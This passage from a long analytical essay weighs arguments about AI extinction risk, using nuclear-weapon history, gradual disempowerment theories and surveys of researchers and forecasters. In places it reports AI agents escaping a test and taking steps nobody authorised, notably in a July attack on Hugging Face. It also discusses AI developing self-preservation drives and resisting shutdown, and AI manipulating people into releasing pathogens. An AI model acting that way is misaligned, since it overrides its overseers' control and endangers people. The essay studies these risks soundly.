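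This is good evidence that an exaggerated danger can do enormous damage, but weaker evidence that fear of extinction distracts people from social problems. The alarm that led to the Iraq War and the arms race was mostly fear of what an enemy would do with a bomb. People who feared for the whole species, like Russell, usually wanted governments to build fewer weapons and spend less on them. Even if Congress had saved a trillion dollars on missiles, it might have used the money to cut taxes and left the Navajo miners waiting.

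### Disarmament and civil rights

Fear of nuclear war does not seem to have distracted the people who faced the worst social problems from those problems. Vincent Intondi's *African Americans Against the Bomb* (2015) records many who campaigned on both. W. E. B. Du Bois, the sociologist who helped to found the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), gathered signatures in 1950 for a worldwide ban on atomic weapons. Bayard Rustin, who later organised the March on Washington, travelled to Ghana in 1959 to join a protest against France's plan to test its bomb in the Sahara. Martin Luther King asked what social justice would be worth if people were free only to face atomic war together.

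These activists thought the two problems had the same causes. White governments tested their weapons on land where other people lived, mined uranium in the Congo, and paid for the weapons with money that poor neighbourhoods needed. So the activists saw opposing the bomb as part of working for equality.

But combining the causes drew opposition. In 1951 the government prosecuted Du Bois as an unregistered foreign agent over his peace work. The judge acquitted him, but several civil rights organisations kept their distance from him and his cause. When King spoke out against the Vietnam war in 1967, the NAACP's board called it a serious tactical mistake to merge the civil rights and peace movements. Its members worried about losing allies in government, which is different from worrying that people can't care about both causes.

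Intondi looked for people who combined the two causes, so we can't learn from his book how many activists dropped one for the other, but it does show that nobody had to. Some health workers now make a similar case. *Opposing Forced Displacement and Nuclear War is a Professional Obligation* is a call for doctors and nurses to campaign both against nuclear war and for families driven from their homes by shelling.

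The campaign against nuclear tests better shows when the causes help each other. In the late 1950s, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element from fallout. This gave parents who had never marched against nuclear war a reason to oppose the tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground.

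The treaty reduced the harm to children, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept building weapons. The historian Paul Boyer found that American public concern about nuclear war then faded for more than a decade, while the arsenals grew. One of the reasons he gives, along with Vietnam and others, is that the treaty made people feel safer than they were. Here, reducing a present harm seems to have drawn attention away from the larger danger, whereas the usual charge is that talk of the larger danger distracts from present harms.

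In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the movement began with concern for the health of local people. In February 1989, after an underground test leaked radioactive gas, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to call for protests. He and his supporters named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk to include the Americans who lived near the Nevada test site. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up a few months later, Kazakhstan inherited more than 1,000 nuclear warheads, and by 1995 it had sent them all to Russia. American money and diplomatic pressure were major reasons, but so was the opposition of a public that had lived beside the tests for 40 years.

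## What the nuclear comparison shows about AI, and where it fails

Governments created the nuclear danger, and hardly anyone thinks it is small for that reason. Yet many critics of the extinction claim reason this way about AI. They argue roughly as follows:

1. AI's dangers come from what people, companies and states do with it.
2. They are therefore social problems.
3. They are therefore not extinction risks.

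People who fear loss of control would dispute the first step, but if it is true, the second follows, because that is all "social" means here. The third step needs the further assumption that no social problem could kill everyone, which critics seldom defend.

Nuclear weapons make that assumption hard to believe. The famine that Xia and colleagues modelled would probably leave survivors, so it shows only that a social problem can threaten people in every country.

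The old worry that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the air is a more extreme case. If it had, a weapon that a government ordered and paid for would have killed everyone. Physicists calculated that it wouldn't, and their answer didn't depend on whether the bomb was a government project. The industrial gases in the RAND study are a similar case, since a state could in principle order its factories to make them.

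The nuclear comparison refutes the critics' reasoning, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. If a man says his mushroom must be safe to eat because it grew in an ordinary wood, you can answer that death caps grow in ordinary woods too, and they kill people. He then has no good reason to think his mushroom is safe, but someone would still have to examine it to find out whether it is poisonous.

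AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, but is making it more likely that humans will. This danger doesn't depend on the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. If the argument is right, AI could contribute to a war as bad as any other nuclear war, even though humans would make the decisions that led to it.

### The human frailty argument

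A better argument accepts that social problems can be enormous and says that the remedy is social too. If the danger always runs through people, then making people and institutions less careless should be enough. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary limits such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, in organisations as well as individuals. A designer may fail to foresee how a system will behave, a user may trust it too much, and a regulator may favour one group over another. In outline, the argument says:

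1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Michael Hiltzik made a version of this argument in his September 2026 column in the Los Angeles Times. He writes that AI does nothing entirely on its own, and that we should worry about the humans behind it. One of his examples is a primary school that the United States bombed at the start of the Iran war, killing as many as 180 people, most of them girls. He says the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target, but insists that humans, not AI, bombed it.

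He is right about who is responsible. But he also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who promised that humans would always make the final decision to shoot and added that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. Stanislav Petrov had minutes, which gave him enough time to doubt the Soviet warning system. An officer with a few seconds would be just as responsible for the decision but much less able to check it.

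Humans also play a part in almost any disaster. The Castle Bravo test dropped ash on Rongelap, although nobody had chosen to poison the islanders. Safety depends more on whether somebody can still stop a process than on whether somebody started it.

Swoboda and colleagues give several replies to the argument, including that people may need to study the disaster scenarios to find out which frailties matter. The July attack on Hugging Face is a good example. To build a safer test, OpenAI would have had to imagine hundreds of agents working together to break out of it, which is the kind of scenario that, according to the argument, we can mostly ignore.

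They also doubt the first premise, because researchers who work separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender could call the lack of coordination a frailty too, but if every mistake or gap in knowledge counts as frailty, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do. Correcting the miscalculation behind Castle Bravo, for example, took more physics, even if you could call the miscalculation a human frailty.

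Their last worry is that people may be unable to overcome their frailties in time, especially if they get only one chance with a superintelligence. They point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. That is a reason to doubt anyone's ability to judge the danger, whether they recommend drastic measures or think none are needed.

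The history of nuclear weapons suggests that better institutions and technical work complement each other. Treaties and hotlines helped, but so did permissive action links, the coded locks that engineers had to invent to stop anyone from using a warhead without authorisation. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recount that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union. They also quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, who wants an equivalent for AI that rivals would want each other to use.

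### Small harms that add up

The two sides have often agreed that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this remark in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and disagrees, arguing that the harms Gebru worries about could build up to a catastrophe.

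She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. The disruptions do more damage together than separately because a failure in one system strains others. For example, a bank may survive a cyberattack, but not if customers have stopped believing its announcements and all withdraw their money.

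Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has weakened trust in governments, and household devices have given criminals new ways into networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. People don't trust official instructions, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

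She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Even in the worst models of nuclear war, which destroys far more than a blackout, many people survive.

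Her argument therefore supports existential risk in the broad sense better than it supports the extinction claim. Disease may be the exception. In her story, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and RAND thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone. If disinformation had made people stop trusting their doctors, society would isolate the sick too late, so a present harm would make an extinction risk worse.

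If she is right, a government that reduces disinformation or makes its power grid harder to attack is also reducing existential risk. Many critics of the extinction claim would welcome that, though it contradicts their view that the two subjects compete. She does not claim that every social harm can grow this way. An algorithm that unfairly refuses someone a flat deserves attention even if it could never contribute to a collapse.

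### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that needs no cyberattack, war or scheming machine. David Krueger, one of its six authors, also worked on the Statement on AI Risk. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

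If AI did most of the work, that second protection would disappear. Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from its citizens' work. If half of them stop working in protest, it loses $45. If AI companies instead pay $95 of every $100 and citizens pay $5, the government loses only $2.50 from the same strike and can ignore the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable. Even these states need soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or let the government fall. A state with automated forces would have nobody in the position of Vasily Arkhipov, who could argue against firing the nuclear torpedo in 1962 because he was on board the submarine.

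The obvious remedies can cause other problems. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still eat, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If a government refuses to automate while its rivals go ahead, it may fall behind them economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say. The extreme version resembles Critch and Tsimerman's story of the solar panels, with AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. Every system could be doing what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each one with its designers' intentions would not be enough. This possibility is also a serious problem for the human frailty argument, which relies on institutions to control AI, because those institutions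 might stop answering to people before they had brought AI under control.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out resistance. People fight back when a technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers bargained and went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

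Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without major conflict is implausible. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. The disagreement is partly about timing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. During that stage, many workers would still have labor that employers need. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict.

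*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a more optimistic reply, saying that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that redistribution can help those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to survive, but they fear that politicians will rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws mean, so that elections have less and less effect.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that lets software run its tax system for ten years and then takes back control has not been permanently disempowered, because it kept the power to change the rules, as people often do when they delegate decisions.

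The step from losing influence to dying out is the weakest part of the theory. Rulers of oil states have often bought their citizens' loyalty with subsidies and public jobs instead of letting them starve. Kulveit and colleagues chose this comparison, though it is imperfect because those rulers still needed some of their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that workers' share of national income should fall a long way before anybody faces extinction. If AI does most jobs and that share stays near 60 per cent, something is wrong with the argument.

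### The comparison point by point

Nuclear weapons can serve as a counterexample even if they are unlike AI in most ways, but people often use the comparison for more than that. Klyman and Piliero report that Musk has called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. They also report that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Altman suggested an AI agency modelled on America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such claims and proposals depend on how alike the two technologies are.

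Klyman and Piliero list many similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, have led to arms races between great powers, and create a risk of miscalculation. The two authors also say that both pose catastrophic risks and can cause mutual assured destruction. A sceptic would deny this of AI, so the list cannot be evidence that AI is dangerous. Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more than the similarities.

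| | Nuclear weapons | AI | What the difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of mass killing | Two cities in 1945 | None so far | AI looks safer |
| Purpose | Destruction | Almost any kind of work | Safer in design, harder to restrict |
| Scarce ingredient | Uranium or plutonium | Chips, then a file that people can copy | AI looks more dangerous |
| Owners | Nine states | Mostly companies | Mainly a matter for policy |
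| If nobody gives an order | Nothing happens | An agent may take steps nobody asked for | AI looks more dangerous |

The best reason to rate AI as less dangerous than nuclear weapons is that its dangers are less proven. After August 1945 nobody could doubt that one bomb could destroy a city. The worldwide famine that a nuclear war could cause is still an inference, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that researchers are still learning about the global effects from new climate models. But that inference starts from a weapon known to work. With AI, both the power to kill on a huge scale and the worldwide result are inferences.

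The lack of proof that AI could kill everyone is little reassurance if the first proof would be the disaster itself. Einstein was right to sign a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt about a bomb that nobody had built. But physicists had already measured the energy that uranium releases when it splits, while people who predict that AI will kill everyone have no comparable measurement.

James Lewis goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. He says nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, and he thinks films from *Dr. Strangelove* to *Godzilla* taught people to expect the same from later inventions. That may explain why the fear appeals to people, but it does not show the fear is mistaken. Lewis also uses "existential"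 for catastrophes short of extinction, applying it to a war that would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies. By that standard, AI could be an existential threat without coming close to killing everyone.

A bomb that works as intended destroys a city, while an AI product that works as intended writes software or helps a doctor, so most AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent disasters. But AI's peaceful uses make it harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. A country can run nuclear power stations without making weapons-grade material, so inspectors can look for the steps that only a bomb requires. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

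Both technologies need scarce materials at the start. Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the computing power needed to build AI models at more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Once a company has trained a model and released it openly, though, anyone with suitable computers can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. The number of owners matters because it takes only one of them to cause a disaster. If each of n owners independently has a probability p of causing one, then

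P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster over ten years. With nine owners, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9 per cent. With 100 owners it is about 63 per cent, and each owner's risk would have to be about eleven times lower to bring the total back to 9 per cent. Real owners are not equally dangerous, and the AI models that anyone can download are usually weaker than the newest ones. Still, nobody can reform everyone who might download a model, when reforming even nine nuclear-armed governments is hard.

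Private ownership of AI affects what governments can do about the danger more than it affects the danger itself. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Competition may push companies to take risks, but a government can inspect a company or order it to stop, and nobody can do that to a nuclear power. Klyman and Piliero propose copying agreements that limit behaviour instead of possession, such as the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Kasirzadeh wants controls like those on nuclear weapons for the most advanced AI, and a network of regulators for accumulating harms, like the one that monitors the financial system. None of these proposals depends on AI being as deadly as a nuclear bomb, and being harder to control would not make it deadlier.

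The last difference in the table is the strongest objection to the argument that the danger is only people. Accidents aside, a warhead stays in its silo until somebody decides to launch it, and that person can refuse. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI designed the test and switched it on, but the agents took the later steps. Nobody at OpenAI refused permission because nobody there knew what the agents were doing. AI is therefore harder to control than a bomb, but for now it has far less destructive power, because an agent would have to get control of weapons, laboratories or factories before it could kill as many people as a warhead can.

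### Nuclear winter or climate change instead

Some critics would keep the nuclear comparison but focus on a different nuclear danger. In *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is less like the sudden destruction of a nuclear war than the uncertain chain of effects in a nuclear winter. They point to disinformation, polarisation and fake media as disruptions that have already begun, and warn that all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

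The comparison with nuclear winter fits Kasirzadeh's account well and leaves room for disasters that fall short of extinction. Nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions, so the comparison is no milder. But nuclear winter is much easier to study than social disruption. Scientists can estimate how many tonnes of soot would rise and how much harvests would shrink, but nobody has a similar figure for how much disinformation a democracy can withstand.

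In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute in Washington, David Moschella prefers to compare AI to climate change. He argues that AI, like fossil fuel, is useful and widespread, and that its risks build up over time. He adds that AI is not mainly a military technology, and that the threat of retaliation has long reduced the risk of nuclear war. Such a threat might also stop one government from attacking another with AI, but it can't prevent an accident, because nobody has decided to attack.

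Climate change is a social problem that reaches every country, so it doesn't support the idea that social problems stay small. Moschella expects warnings and meetings about AI to produce gradual changes, as they have with the climate, and he thinks this is the best way forward. That would be sensible if the danger grew slowly enough for people to notice and correct their mistakes. He assumes it will, and his case for patience depends on his belief, stated in 2023, that machines with more general intelligence than humans will not arrive "for a very long time, if ever".

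## What AI researchers and forecasters say when asked

Newspapers often quote Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two famous researchers who disagree about the risk, but their opinions don't show what a typical AI researcher thinks. Several teams have tried to find that out by putting the same question to thousands of researchers, including ones who never talk to journalists.

### The AI Impacts surveys

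The most quoted numbers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led it four times, starting in 2016. For the 2023 round, she and her colleagues wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent of those reached. They published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

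Of these, 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it severely disempowered for good. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

Grace's team collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 left. This time the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The respondents answered a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. The team thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

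The doubling of the median in 14 months may overstate how much fear grew, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small number of people near the middle change their minds.

Critics of the survey worry about who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Grace's team found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but could not compare the fears of those who replied with those of researchers who didn't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods,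 and acknowledges that her brief account of the 2022 round may have contributed.

### The typical answer and the average one

Suppose nine researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5, but the mean is 16. If the highest answer were 35 instead of 80, the mean would fall to 11 and the median would still be 5.

The real answers have the same lopsided shape. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 round. A quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less, half said 10 or less, and three quarters said 25 or less. Those three figures limit how much the less worried people can have added to the mean:

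¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 25 = 9 percentage points at most

The mean was about 18 per cent, so the most worried quarter must have averaged at least 37 per cent and accounted for at least half of the mean.

AI researchers put the risk at 18 per cent on average, but half of them put it at 10 per cent or less, so campaigners and sceptics can each cite a correct figure. Some reporters confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience called the 2023 median of 5 per cent a mean, when the real mean was more than three times as high.

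### How wording moves the answer

Grace's team divided the 2023 respondents among three versions of the question. All three asked about the same two outcomes.

| What the question named as the cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

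These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so chance could explain some of the gap, but the 2022 round had produced the same two medians. A more likely explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause.

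The team also asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The effects ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. In their answers, 38 per cent of researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent on the direct questions, depending on the version. Dividing a fixed total may have reminded people that things could also go well.

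Every direct version of the question combines extinction with disempowerment, and people who quote the results often leave out disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the makers of TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey cannot support this claim because its answers don't give a separate figure for extinction. A researcher who answered 10 per cent might have meant 1 per cent for extinction and 9 per cent for a future in which people live comfortably but machines make all the decisions.

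Researchers' answers look very different when they are asked what worries them instead of being asked for a probability. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and they analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote a response, 3 per cent named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misinformation (8.8), jobs (7.1) and hype (5.1).

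O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. They also object to AI Impacts' practice of asking experts for the probability of extinction, because it treats experts as if they had special access to the future and hides how unsure they are. That is a good criticism, but their own finding that 3 per cent of researchers named extinction as a worry is also easy to misuse. No worry dominated the answers, and only 4.5 per cent named bias. Anyone who treats the 3 per cent as proof that researchers don't take extinction seriously would have to conclude nearly the same about discrimination.

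The December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey gave a similar result to O'Donovan's open question. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. It is odd for people to put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and yet worry more about false information. Perhaps they expected ruin to be more than thirty years away, or perhaps some gave a probability only because they were asked for one.

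### What forecasters say

Superforecasters are people researchers have identified as unusually accurate at predicting events over the next few months or years, usually in politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 of them and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for several months, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

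Unlike AI Impacts, the institute asked about extinction separately, and defined it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, their figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. At the end, the worried half put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Over that period, the sceptics gave extinction or other very bad outcomes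 from AI a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group gave them 40 per cent.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that neither group was clearly more accurate across all subjects. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it that July. But the best short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the others.

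Forecasters with good records also disagree. Samotsvety, a group that has won forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, a figure that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses in its calculations. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Still, the difference in wording seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold.

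The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and scores their forecasts as the forecast dates pass. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked them in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That minimum is about 830 million people, which would leave nearly 7.5 billion alive.

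Other studies count much smaller disasters as catastrophes. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody did more to prevent it. An outcome would count as catastrophic if it killed a million people, about one person in 8,300, or if it caused 100 billion dollars in losses, which a severe computer failure could do without killing anybody.

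*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. Their result matches the latest human median but is not independent support for it, because the models learned from what people have written, including articles about these surveys.

### Agreement about what?

People in this debate tend to conflate three claims: that the danger deserves attention, that it has a certain probability, and that it would happen in a certain way. Researchers widely agree only on the first.

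For his paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 replied. Of those who replied, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

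The same mixture of views probably exists among the signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety still hosts on its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page. They endorsed only a priority. The list of names also doesn't show how many people declined to sign, so polls are more useful. In the December 2024 round, 72 per cent of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that pollsters read the Statement's sentence to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, and 70 per cent agreed with it. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the following year.

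Even people who want more safety research disagree about what else to do. In the same AI Impacts round, 34 per cent of researchers were most hopeful about a future with faster AI development, 34 per cent about one with slower development, and 29 per cent about one with development at the current speed.

Researchers and other experts do not agree on the probability. A quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey said 1 per cent or less and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar spread in November 2026, when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence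 for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said that too little was known to give any estimate, which is a reasonable answer but one that a median cannot include.

Researchers also disagree about how a disaster would happen. Of Field's respondents, 51 per cent thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Another 37 per cent thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Only 27 per cent believed that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. Field found that these beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always turn it off, while those who saw it as an agent tended to reject both ideas.

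The "tool" group also knew less about the theory. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the theory of why an AI might resist being switched off. His paper's summary reports that 21 per cent had heard of it, but a table implies that at least 37 per cent knew a little about it. By either figure, most respondents hardly knew one of the main arguments for the danger.

Field concludes that explaining the concepts better would be a good first step. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the theory, so their colleagues' ignorance of it may be as much a result of being unconcerned as a cause. Only about ten of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. They knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

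In a newer poll, the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10 per cent chance. Asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use, 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects such as concentrated power, and fewer chose misalignment. But 63.7 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

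People who predict extinction describe different ways it could happen, and specialists dispute them. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines an AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Soares thinks an AI could use an automated laboratory instead of a person. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answers that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one wrong step ruins it. If this were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects, like Barnett and colleagues, that nobody can test such claims.

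### Who stands where

Well-known people's estimates are even harder to compare than survey answers, because each person chooses the outcome, the date and the conditions, as well as whether to speak at all. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of the big AI companies in autumn 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave one of the lower figures, called his own estimate absurdly high.

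*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the higher estimates and notes the conditions attached to them. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives Hinton's September 2026 figure. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano gave no number that month.

| Who | What might happen | How likely | When, or on what condition |
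|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Existential catastrophe | 99% | If people build AI better than humans |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% | No date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Over 10% | Within ten years |
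| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 10% | Possibly within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | Very soon |
| Yann LeCun | Existential catastrophe | Effectively zero | |

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe. In September 2026, they wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others. The paper is more cautious than most entries in the table. It warns that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI but says "much uncertainty" remains, and it asks governments first of all to find out how far companies have automated their own research.

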